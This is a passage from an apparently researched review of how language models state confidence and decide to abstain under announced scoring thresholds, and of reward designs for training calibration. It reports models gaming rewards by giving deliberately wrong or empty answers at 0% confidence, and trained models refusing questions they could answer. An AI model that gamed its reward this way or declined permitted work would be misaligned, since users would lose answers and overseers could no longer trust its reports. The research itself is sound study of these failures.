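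| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9, which raises the penalty for an error from 1 point to 9, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it, although a higher penalty should increase abstention.

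Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A request for a reply of only a few words produced 9%, while permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, produced 55%. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found that the effect of such permission varies widely between models. With it, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of PopQA questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%.

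A model that already abstains on 93% of questions at t = 0.5 has little room to abstain more. But Moon also tested four other open models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their abstention rates rose by at most 3.4 points. The small models may instead have followed the rule but had very low confidence in their answers. A model that gives nearly every answer less than a 50% chance of being right should decline nearly everything at all three thresholds.

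The final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at t = 0.5. When forced to answer, it was right only 32% of the time, but confidence low enough to explain declining so many questions would still be too low. When Moon converted the 12 models' P(True) figures into calibrated probabilities, they exceeded 0.5 on an average of 46% of the questions, and 71% of the answers to those questions were right.

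### Raising the stakes

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty much more widely. They told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, and let them either answer with a stated confidence or reply "ABSTAIN". On Humanity's Last Exam, abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose. For penalties of 10 and above, the confidence needed to justify answering is at least 0.91. GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 0.67, but only 26% of its decisions matched what its stated confidence and the penalty required. Also telling it to use its confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

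These prompts named the abstention reply, so naming it is not always enough to make models abstain. Their request for the model's "best answer in your own words" may have encouraged answering, whereas Moon's line allowed only an answer or "I abstain".

Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' own decisions and applied the correct threshold to their stated confidence. GPT-5-mini's score at the high penalties, divided by 1 + L to make different penalties comparable, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. The paper concludes that models often have accurate estimates of their uncertainty but fail to act on them. This overstates their accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, where their expected calibration errors ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. The conclusion has better support on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level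 science questions, where GPT-5-mini's calibration error was 0.09 and the external threshold raised its average score over all penalties from 0.25 to 0.32.

Agreement between a model's stated confidence and its decisions is an imperfect measure of whether it follows the scoring rule. A model that states 100% confidence in every answer and never abstains scores perfectly on agreement, whatever the penalty for wrong answers and however many it gets wrong.

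Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responds far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. Their standard prompt announced 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. If a is the reward for a right answer, b the penalty for a wrong one and g the reward for abstaining, answering pays when the probability of being right exceeds

(b + g)/(a + b).

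The confidence threshold for answering is 0.7 under the standard payoffs. To learn what a model would have answered, the researchers required a best guess after every abstention. With the standard payoffs and no other guidance about when to abstain, GPT-5 mini withheld 48% of its wrong answers. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer to 100 moves the threshold to 0.994, but the model withheld 47%. When the reward for abstaining was raised to 40, it withheld 78%. Under that rule, the model should always abstain, because even a right answer earns only 1 point, but it still gave 68% of its right answers.

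In Moon's prompts, the threshold was also the reward for abstaining, and raising it had little effect. Moon suggests the two results are consistent if whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns.

### A check that needs no probabilities

Nobody can observe a model's own probability of being correct, so Moon looked for decisions that no set of probabilities could justify. Suppose a model declines a question at t = 0.5 but answers it at t = 0.9. Declining follows the rule only if the model's probability is at most 0.5, and answering follows it only if the probability is above 0.9. If that probability does not depend on the stated threshold, at least one of the decisions breaks the rule.

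Without the line that named the reply, the models made such inconsistent decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions across five thresholds, and one model did so on 40.1%. With the line, the figure was between 0.2% and 7.6%. Consistency is necessary for compliance but does not prove it, because a model that declines every question is perfectly consistent.

The check assumes that the prompt does not change the model's beliefs. A prompt that demands 90% certainty might make a model more confident or change how it reasons about the question, and the experiment cannot rule this out. Small accidental differences in how a model processes two prompts could also reverse some close decisions. The 13.5% is therefore evidence against the model both keeping its beliefs fixed and following the rule, but it is not a rate of mistakes.

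### Supplying the probability

A model that ignores the threshold may lack a usable probability to compare with it. To test this, Moon prompted each model with a question, its own answer and a stated probability that the answer was correct (70%, for example), and asked it whether to give the answer or abstain. The supplied probabilities ranged from 20% to 95%, and the thresholds were 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

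A model that follows the rule gives an answer with a supplied probability of 70% when the threshold t is 0.5 and withholds it when t is 0.9. At both thresholds, it withholds an answer at 20% and gives one at 95%. Moon therefore measured how much more likely a model was to give the answer at t = 0.5 than at t = 0.9 for probabilities between 60% and 85%, then subtracted the same difference for 20%, 40% and 95%. The resulting score is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold. The average score was 0.037.

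That number penalizes a model for responding gradually, since one with correct thresholds but a gentle slope could score 0.22. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also weighted their own P(True) about as heavily as the stated probability, so the test does not isolate how they use the threshold. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the stated probability and still barely responded to t.

When Moon removed the question and answer and left only an unspecified "candidate answer" with its probability, the average rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 models reached 0.30 to 0.51. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, found a similar contrast in commercial models. In one setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6% to 42% of GPQA questions, but they refused 93% to 99% of the time when given a bare gamble with four options and the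 same payoffs.

Wu and colleagues infer that the models can reason about expected value but fail to combine that skill with answering a question and judging the answer. They tried using separate prompts to get, in turn, an answer, a confidence in it, and the decision whether to answer. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, this raised the average GPQA score of six commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the same steps in a single prompt did not consistently help. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also improved with separate prompts, from −1.74 to −0.52 and from −1.41 to −0.23 respectively.

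All these GPQA scores are still lower than the score for refusing every question. Separating the steps also lowered average scores when the penalty for errors was small, because the models kept refusing questions even when a random guess had a positive expected score.

A model's skill at the abstract problem does not necessarily affect its decisions about real questions. Two of Moon's additional models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 when given the probability of a real answer. When they had to judge their own answers, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

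Moon's study tested every condition on the same kind of question, with hypotheses fixed before grading, but it is the work of one independent researcher and covers only short factual questions. The 12 main models come from four related training recipes and have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the additional models have at most 32 billion. In three families, the larger model responded more to the threshold when given the probability, so the results may not carry over to frontier models.

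### Confidence as a cause of abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that models do use confidence to decide whether to abstain, which might seem to contradict Moon. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on SimpleQA questions they had converted to four-option multiple choice.

The models first answered without the option to abstain, and the researchers converted the probability of the chosen option into a calibrated confidence. They then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its earlier confidence predicted its abstentions about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or features of its wording did. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to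 answer when its confidence was about 77%, although the prompt stated no threshold.

To test for causation, the researchers changed Gemma's hidden states. They averaged the hidden states for 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, then subtracted the average for 25 questions on which the preference was weak. They added the difference to the hidden states on other questions to raise Gemma's confidence, or subtracted it to lower it. Gemma normally abstained on 28.2% of questions. Adding the difference cut this to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised it to 66.5%. The researchers estimated that 67% of the effect came through changed confidence and 26% through a changed rule for turning confidence into a decision.

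The experiment clearly shows that this internal signal controls abstention. It is less certain that the signal is confidence in being right, because the researchers selected the 50 questions partly by how probable the abstention option was. In the 67% figure, a fall in the probability of abstaining also counts as a change in confidence, though that probability is very close to the decision to abstain. Confidence measured before the models could abstain predicted abstention in all four models, and that result does not have this problem.

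Confidence can drive abstention even if the stated threshold, t, has no effect. If a model always abstained when its confidence was below 0.77, changing its confidence would change its decisions, but raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 would not. The causal experiment is therefore about which questions a model declines, while Moon's main result is about whether the model's cut-off changes with t.

The two studies do differ on the cut-off, since GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose. It is a much larger model than Moon's, it faced multiple-choice questions, and its prompt told it to rate its answer silently and then compare the rating with the threshold. Even so, it applied the threshold badly. The stated threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

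1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both quantities in percent. For a compliant model, it would equal the confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was already as likely to abstain as to answer when the prompt required only 46%. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was 10%, although a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

The prompt mattered here too. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that led Gemma to abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. They also excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it had abstained on only 4% of questions. Their findings about thresholds therefore describe models and prompts that could already produce frequent abstention.

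### Moving the threshold outside the model

A developer who wants a particular threshold can have a program apply it. In Moon's version, the model always answers, and the program shows the answer only if P(True) exceeds t. Raw P(True) is too poorly calibrated for this, and at t = 0.75 using it did worse than always abstaining. Moon therefore used questions with known answers to replace each raw value with the fraction of answers near that value that were correct.

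By design, the program's coverage can only fall or stay the same as the threshold t rises. The table compares the program with the prompt that named "I abstain", with results averaged over the 12 models. The gain is how many more points per question a method earns than always abstaining would, where a right answer earns 1 and an abstention earns t.

| t | Answered: line / program | Right when answering: line / program | Gain: line / program |
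|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | 0.025 / 0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | 0.008 / 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | −0.005 / 0.001 |

The program clearly did better at 0.5. The difference at 0.75 could be due to chance, and at 0.9 neither policy gained or lost much on this scale. When Moon had the program answer only as many questions as the models had, its choices were not clearly more accurate, so its advantage at 0.5 probably came from answering more questions rather than from choosing them better.

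The known answers in that comparison came from the same test. When Moon calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the program answered 29% of questions at t = 0.75 and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. When calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious but safe, beating the prompted models at 0.5 and roughly matching them at 0.75. This is probably because the same P(True) corresponds to fewer right answers on obscure subjects than on familiar trivia. An external threshold guarantees that the system responds to t, but it leads to good decisions only if the calibration questions resemble the ones users ask.

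### Training a model on the threshold

Moon also tried to teach OLMo 3 7B the rule directly. The training data had 2,276 TriviaQA questions, each with several versions of the prompt. When the prompt included t = 0.5 or t = 0.9, the correct output was an answer if the model's calibrated P(True) exceeded t, and "I don't know" otherwise. When the prompt included no threshold or ruled out abstaining, the correct output was always an answer.

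The trained model answered 31% of test questions at t = 0.5 and none at t = 0.9, but it had not learned a rule that covered other values of t. At t = 0.3, it should have answered more questions than at 0.5, but it answered only 17%. At t = 0.75, it answered 1% and withheld about 95% of the right answers whose calibrated probability was above 0.75. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at t = 0.75 from 1% to more than 93%.

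Training on four thresholds instead of two worked better. Coverage fell from 64% at t = 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and inconsistent decisions almost disappeared. The model scored better than always abstaining at 0.4 and 0.6, which were not in its training, but not at 0.75. At thresholds it had not seen, its decisions matched the rule for the stated threshold no better than the rule for a neighbouring one. Asking for a short reply again made it answer 93% of questions.

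This second attempt was a single run, added after the first results were known, and it used 50% more training examples, so the extra thresholds may not explain all of the improvement. Not every model failed at 0.75. Qwen2.5 7B, trained on two thresholds, raised its score there from −0.054 per question before training to 0.088 after. The experiments show that a small model can learn to answer less as the threshold rises, but that one unrelated sentence can undo what it has learned.

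### What an abstention rate leaves out

The models in Moon's experiment that abstained 91% of the time hardly responded to the threshold. A model that followed the rule but knew few of the answers could abstain just as often. Only a comparison across thresholds can distinguish the two cases, because a good score at one threshold doesn't show that a model is following the rule. OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 points per question at t = 0.75 without the line that named the reply, well above the score for always abstaining. Yet it declined 40% of questions at t = 0.5, 36% at 0.75 and 37% at 0.9.

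The abstention rate also doesn't show which questions the model declined. The *I-CALM* prompt combines a request for stated confidence, announced payoffs and five written principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Zong and colleagues compared it on Llama 3 8B with two cut-offs, one on stated confidence and one on token probability. They set the cut-offs so that all three methods had the same abstention rate, answering 45% of PopQA. The *I-CALM* prompt kept 81% of the model's right answers, compared with 64% for the stated-confidence cut-off and 55% for the token-probability cut-off. On GPT-5 mini, however, the stated-confidence cut-off did slightly better than the *I-CALM* prompt.

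A model can decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong and still not follow the scoring rule. The announced payoffs implied that a model should answer only when its confidence was above 0.7, so a model that followed the rule and had accurate confidence would have been right on more than 70% of the questions it answered. Under the *I-CALM* prompt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right on 68%, GPT-5 mini on 65% and Llama 3 8B on 49%.

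Even the count of abstentions depends on the grader. When the prompt left out the line naming the abstention reply, 12.7% of the replies in Moon's study declared an abstention in their first sentence. The language model grading the replies classified another 7.7% as abstentions based on their content. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly all abstentions were in this second group, so a program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" counted almost none.

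## Training a model on its confidence score

Telling a model the scoring rule often changes its behaviour very little. A developer can instead use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. Many recent experiments do this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several replies to the same question, and a program scores each one. Training then makes the replies that score above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable. The result therefore depends on how the score ranks the replies.

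### What a binary reward leaves out

The usual reward for training models to reason is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model also states a confidence x. If its answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p, whatever x is. The same answer gets the same reward at 20% confidence as at 100%, so this reward does not directly train the stated confidence. The stated confidence can still drift as training changes the model.

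Training with a binary reward, which scores only whether the answer is correct, can make a model's stated confidence better or worse. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. The trained model got 63.0% right. Its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.37, an expected calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores a model with that accuracy would get by claiming 100% every time. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with a binary reward, and the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.715 to 0.786 on a hard maths test.

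A binary reward can reduce abstention. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) considers a group with one abstention and one wrong answer. Both get the lowest reward, so neither beats the average and training does not favour the abstention. If the group also contains a right answer, training discourages the abstention as much as the error. In the paper's experiments with this reward, abstention soon fell to nearly zero.

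### Correctness minus squared error

Damani and colleagues add the Brier penalty to the binary reward. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (x − y)².

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − x)², and a wrong one earns −x². The expected Brier penalty is (x − p)² + p(1 − p), as shown earlier, so the expected reward is

p − (x − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (x − p)².

An honest report, x = p, scores p² on average, and any other report scores less. Since p² rises with p, the best reply is the most likely answer with its true probability. Suppose a model's credences are 0.40 for Fincher and 0.35 for Coppola. Its expected score is 0.16 for an honest "Fincher", 0.12 for an honest "Coppola" and −0.14 for "Fincher" at 95%. This agrees with the theorem in the paper, though the printed proof has a few sign errors.

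Without the point for a right answer, an honest report earns −p(1 − p). This is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and a certain error is much easier to produce. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, giving it a perfect Brier score but zero accuracy. One point is the smallest bonus that works. With half a point, for example, an honest report would earn p² − p/2, so any answer with p below 0.5 would earn less than a deliberate error reported with 0% confidence.

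The combined reward gives the model only a weak incentive to improve on questions it nearly always fails, because p² is nearly flat close to zero. Raising an answer's chance of being right from 5% to 15% adds 0.10 to the expected binary reward but only 0.02 to the expected combined reward.

### Why the logarithmic score can fail

The logarithmic score is strictly proper too, so it might seem an equally good choice. With it, the reward becomes y + y ln x + (1 − y) ln(1 − x), and an honest report earns

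p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Probability of being right | Honest report, squared error | Honest report, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the logarithmic reward, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model reports 0% confidence, while an answer with a 20% chance of being right earns about −0.30 on average if the model reports 20%. A model therefore does better to give an answer it knows is wrong unless its best answer is more than about 65% likely to be right. Below that threshold, the reward still encourages the model to report its confidence honestly but discourages it from trying to answer correctly.

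The bonus for a right answer must be at least as large as the greatest difference, at any stated confidence x, between the penalty for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. For squared error, the difference is 1 − 2x, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − x)/x), which grows without limit as x approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is large enough unless the stated confidence has a floor. If x cannot go below 1%, the difference is at most ln 99, and a bonus of about 4.6 is enough. Wu and colleagues used a reward of this kind.

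Damani and colleagues tested the prediction on a toy task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. It could also reply "−1" with confidence 0. After training with the logarithmic reward, it gave that reply nearly every time, and it had zero accuracy and a perfect calibration score. After training with squared error instead, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had a calibration error of 0.02.

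On HotpotQA, the logarithmic reward did not cause such a collapse. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for squared error, and calibration error was 0.07, compared with 0.03. The prompt for the toy task had pointed out the option of making deliberate errors, whereas on HotpotQA the model would have had to discover it by itself. The logarithmic reward does create an incentive to make deliberate errors, but a model may never discover this during training.

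### Results in and out of domain

In the main experiment, the researchers trained the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They had removed one of the two key paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the text lacked the information needed to answer many of them. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score. For comparison, the researchers trained a second full-size model, a classifier, to judge whether the binary-trained model's answers were correct.

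| Method | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other tests: right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Binary reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

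The combined reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, the Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but much of that improvement is possible without telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that got 63% right and always stated 63% confidence would score 0.23. The rest of the gain comes from assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, as shown by the AUROC of 0.69.

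On the other six tests, the model trained with the combined reward had an average Brier score of 0.21. It would have averaged 0.17 if, for every question in a test, it had stated a confidence equal to its accuracy on that test. Nobody knows those accuracies in advance, but the comparison shows how far off its overall confidence level was. The model got 91.3% of CommonsenseQA right with a calibration error of 0.30, and 12.1% of SimpleQA right with an error of 0.34. If it was underconfident throughout CommonsenseQA and overconfident throughout SimpleQA, its average confidence was about 61% on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SimpleQA. The binary-trained model had an error of only 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, because it usually claimed near-certainty and the test was easy.

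The combined reward and the classifier were closer in performance after training on maths. The combined reward cut calibration error on maths tests from 0.26 to 0.10, the same as the classifier's, but the classifier had a better AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. The combined reward also improved calibration on two other models, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3-8B, though Qwen3-8B still had a calibration error of 0.23 on HotpotQA.

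### Rewards for abstaining

To get a model to decline doubtful questions, a developer can reward it directly for declining. Wu and colleagues first tried training with the open rubric. Each prompt stated a threshold t, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer lost t/(1 − t) points. The model's refusals hardly depended on t, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. Its ratio of right to wrong answers did not rise with t either.

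The size of the penalties may be part of the cause. An error is penalized 99 points at t = 0.99, and the average penalty over all thresholds is infinite. A model that has not yet learned to take t into account therefore gets the highest expected reward by refusing every question. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which would weaken this incentive but not remove it.

Wu and colleagues then moved the threshold t out of the prompt. The model states a confidence x, and a program shows the answer only if x is at least t. They rescaled the reward for answering or abstaining to lie between −1 and 1 and averaged it over all thresholds. The result is 2xy − x², where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This equals the reward that Damani and colleagues built by adding a proper score to correctness, as Schervish's theorem would lead one to expect.

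The goal of the training is behavioural calibration, which means complying with whatever threshold the user sets. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, the trained 4-billion-parameter model got 39.5% right, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.902. GPT-5, which was given only a prompt, got 68.0% right with an AUROC of 0.706. The small model's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, though it had trained on this kind of problem.

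Wu and colleagues also tested this model on SimpleQA and concluded that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge. The AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704, and the calibration error of 0.459 was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451, though GPT-5's was only 0.098. But the model answered just 5.8% of the questions correctly, so its calibration error implies an average stated confidence of roughly 50%. With a cut-off at 0.5, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 54% of questions, whereas always abstaining would have been correct on 94%.

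*TruthRL* uses a simpler reward with a single threshold. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right is above 0.5. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied retrieved documents with each question.

| Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG | Right | Wrong | No answer |
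|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Training with the three-way reward produced 3.7 fewer right answers and 20.1 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than training with the binary reward, which improves the score at a threshold of 0.5. But about 25.5% of the answers given after three-way training were still wrong, so at a threshold of 0.75 the same replies would score slightly below always abstaining. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four tests, the method scored below always abstaining even at 0.5, for both models and with or without retrieved documents.

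Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding abstentions with −0.5 or 0.5 in training, which moves the threshold to 0.25 or 0.75. They found that 0 worked best, with a score of 37.2 against 30.8 for −0.5 and 34.7 for 0.5. But that score also counts an abstention as 0. If the test counts it as 0.5 instead, the model trained with 0.5 scores highest, with 51.6 against 49.2. The best training reward therefore depends on the threshold that the user cares about, which is consistent with the theory.

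Training for abstention can also make a model decline questions it could have answered. *TruthRL* includes a comparison with R-Tuning, an older method that uses worked examples instead of rewards. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and made "I don't know" the correct reply if none was right. On GSM8K, a school maths test outside the training subject, the trained model declined 91.3% of the questions and got 2.4% right. The untrained model, given only a prompt, got 83.0% right.

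Reinforcement learning can also get stuck at always abstaining, because once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal, no reply beats the average, and training has nothing to reinforce. Damani and colleagues warn that a model that has learned to decline hard questions may stop attempting them and never learn to solve them. Terven and colleagues show that when every reply is an answer, a change in the penalty lowers all the rewards by the same amount and leaves the comparison between replies unchanged. The model therefore has to produce both answers and abstentions before it can learn from the threshold.

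### Training the model or training a selector

Terven and colleagues compared training the model to abstain with training a separate judge of its answers. They used Qwen3-14B and scored a right answer 1 − t, an error −t and an abstention 0, where t is the confidence threshold. This is a scaled-down version of the rules described earlier, so it gives the same incentives. They tested at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in training.

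In the reinforcement learning runs, the model itself chose between an answer and "I don't know". The four versions differed in group size, in whether each question appeared under one threshold or three, and in whether the reward used the stated threshold or a fixed 0.75. Each version ran three times with different random seeds.

The selector was a second copy of Qwen3-14B with a small set of extra trained weights. The researchers trained it to judge answers "True" or "False", using 8,000 of the original model's answers to TriviaQA questions, each marked right or wrong. They calibrated its output on 500 further questions, and a program showed an answer only if the calibrated output exceeded t. The baseline applied the same calibration and threshold to the original model's P(True). The table averages results across the two thresholds, except for the error rates, which are calculated from all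 the answers pooled together.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong when answering | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong when answering | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning, best version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
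| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Its score was higher than the baseline's for every seed. The extra coverage came almost entirely from the stricter threshold, at which calibrated P(True) released only two answers out of 2,000. At the 0.65 threshold, both methods answered about 40% of the questions, and 16.2% of the selector's answers were wrong, compared with 23.0% of the baseline's.

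The changes to reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain. One change, making the reward follow the stated threshold, raised the score by 0.051 and 0.075 for two seeds and lowered it by 0.019 for the third. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by 2.0 percentage points with this reward and by 2.2 points with the fixed one, so the new reward did not make the model visibly more sensitive to the threshold. Moon's small model had learned to answer less often at higher thresholds, but from worked examples instead of rewards.

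Reinforcement learning still helped, as all four versions scored far above the prompted original. In an earlier phase of the project, a reward that penalised errors also beat a binary reward for all three models on both datasets. The reinforcement learning runs were small, with 504 questions each, while the selector learned from 2,000. Even so, the twelve reinforcement learning runs took 23.7 hours and the three selector runs took 1.9, so the selector is more efficient on this evidence.

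On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the selector scored lower than a policy of always abstaining. It ranked answers better than the baseline did, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648, but its probabilities, which were calibrated on TriviaQA, were too high. At a threshold of 0.65, it was wrong on 45.7% of the answers it gave, while a useful policy can be wrong on at most 35%.

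Strict marking accounts for part of the shortfall, because the program accepted only exact matches with a list of reference answers. A person reviewed 150 replies with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 of those marked wrong were right. Correcting only these marks moved the selector's NQ-Open score from −0.012 to −0.004, with a margin of error that includes zero, and hardly changed its advantage on TriviaQA.

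### An old estimate or a new habit

A model that states better confidence percentages after training may already have had good estimates and learned to report them. Or it may have learned a habit, such as saying "40%" whenever a question concerns an obscure person. Either would improve its score on questions like those in training.

Some information about whether a model's answers are right exists before anyone trains it to report its confidence. The percentages stated by Damani and colleagues' binary-trained model had an AUROC of 0.50 on HotpotQA, but the token probabilities of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 achieved with the combined reward. Wei and colleagues found a similar sign in Llama 3.1 8B before they trained it. As they took a majority vote over more of its replies, right answers and abstentions increased and errors fell.

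Prompting alone did little to bring that information into the model's stated confidence. When Damani and colleagues asked the binary-trained model to analyse its uncertainty first, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. A different prompt might have done better, but most of the improvement here came from changing the weights.

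Training can also improve on the original P(True). The selector of Terven and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.852 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.779 for P(True). As a control, they used the same 8,000 marked answers to rescale P(True), which brought no improvement. The selector must therefore have used something that P(True) left out, perhaps unused information inside the original network or a new ability to spot doubtful answers. Since the selector reads only the question and the answer, it may judge the model's own answers much as it would judge answers from another source.

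The level of confidence a model states seems to be more of a habit learned in training. The model trained on HotpotQA stated about 61% confidence on a test where it was right nine times in ten, and about 46% where it was right one time in eight, which suggests that it learned a range on HotpotQA and used it elsewhere. The maths-trained model, which stated roughly 50% confidence on SimpleQA, fits the same pattern. Both models ranked their answers to unfamiliar questions better than before, but their percentages were wrong. The most plausible reading is that training partly reveals and partly sharpens a model's ordering of its answers, and teaches it a confidence scale that suits the training questions.

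Researchers could test this more directly by fitting a probe to the hidden states of the untrained network and trying it on new subjects. If the probe predicted right answers as well as the trained report does, the estimate was probably there already. A weak result would prove less, since a simple probe can miss information that the network encodes in a more complicated form. Damani and colleagues ran a similar test on the binary-trained model. Their probe on its last layer had an AUROC of only 0.55 on HotpotQA, while the same model's token probabilities did much better.

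Researchers could also repeat the test that Kadavath and colleagues ran on P(IK), and check whether the trained model predicts its own successes better than another model's. If it did not, its report would depend little on any estimate of its own knowledge. In a third test, researchers would look for a direction in the hidden states that controls abstention before training, as in the experiment on Gemma, and shift the trained model's hidden states along it. If the stated percentage changed too, the new report would depend on a signal that existed before training. If the percentage changed only with the subject or wording of the question, that would suggest a habit. Training that rewards a model for making its decisions agree with its reported beliefs would need the same checks, because a model could learn that agreement as a habit too.

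## Do stated probabilities behave like beliefs?

Agreement between a model's decisions and its stated probabilities is only one sign of a belief, and researchers have begun to test for others.

### Four marks of a held credence

The woman on the train was 70% sure that she had switched off the gas before anyone asked her. An observer could recognise her credence by four features. It stays about the same when the question is reworded, for example from whether she turned the gas off to whether she shut it off. It is coherent with her credences in related propositions, so she is about 30% sure that she left the gas on and no more than 70% sure that she switched off both the gas and the lights. It guides her actions, such as whether she turns back and which bets she accepts. It also responds to evidence, so it falls if a neighbour texts that the kitchen smells of gas, but not because a taxi home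 turns out to be cheap.

People show these marks imperfectly. For example, they often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites work by Imannezhad and others on such combinations, in which 58.5% of people's judgements broke the laws of probability, compared with 18.8% of GPT-5's. A model can therefore fall short on one of these marks and still do better than people, who clearly have beliefs, so the size of the shortfall matters.

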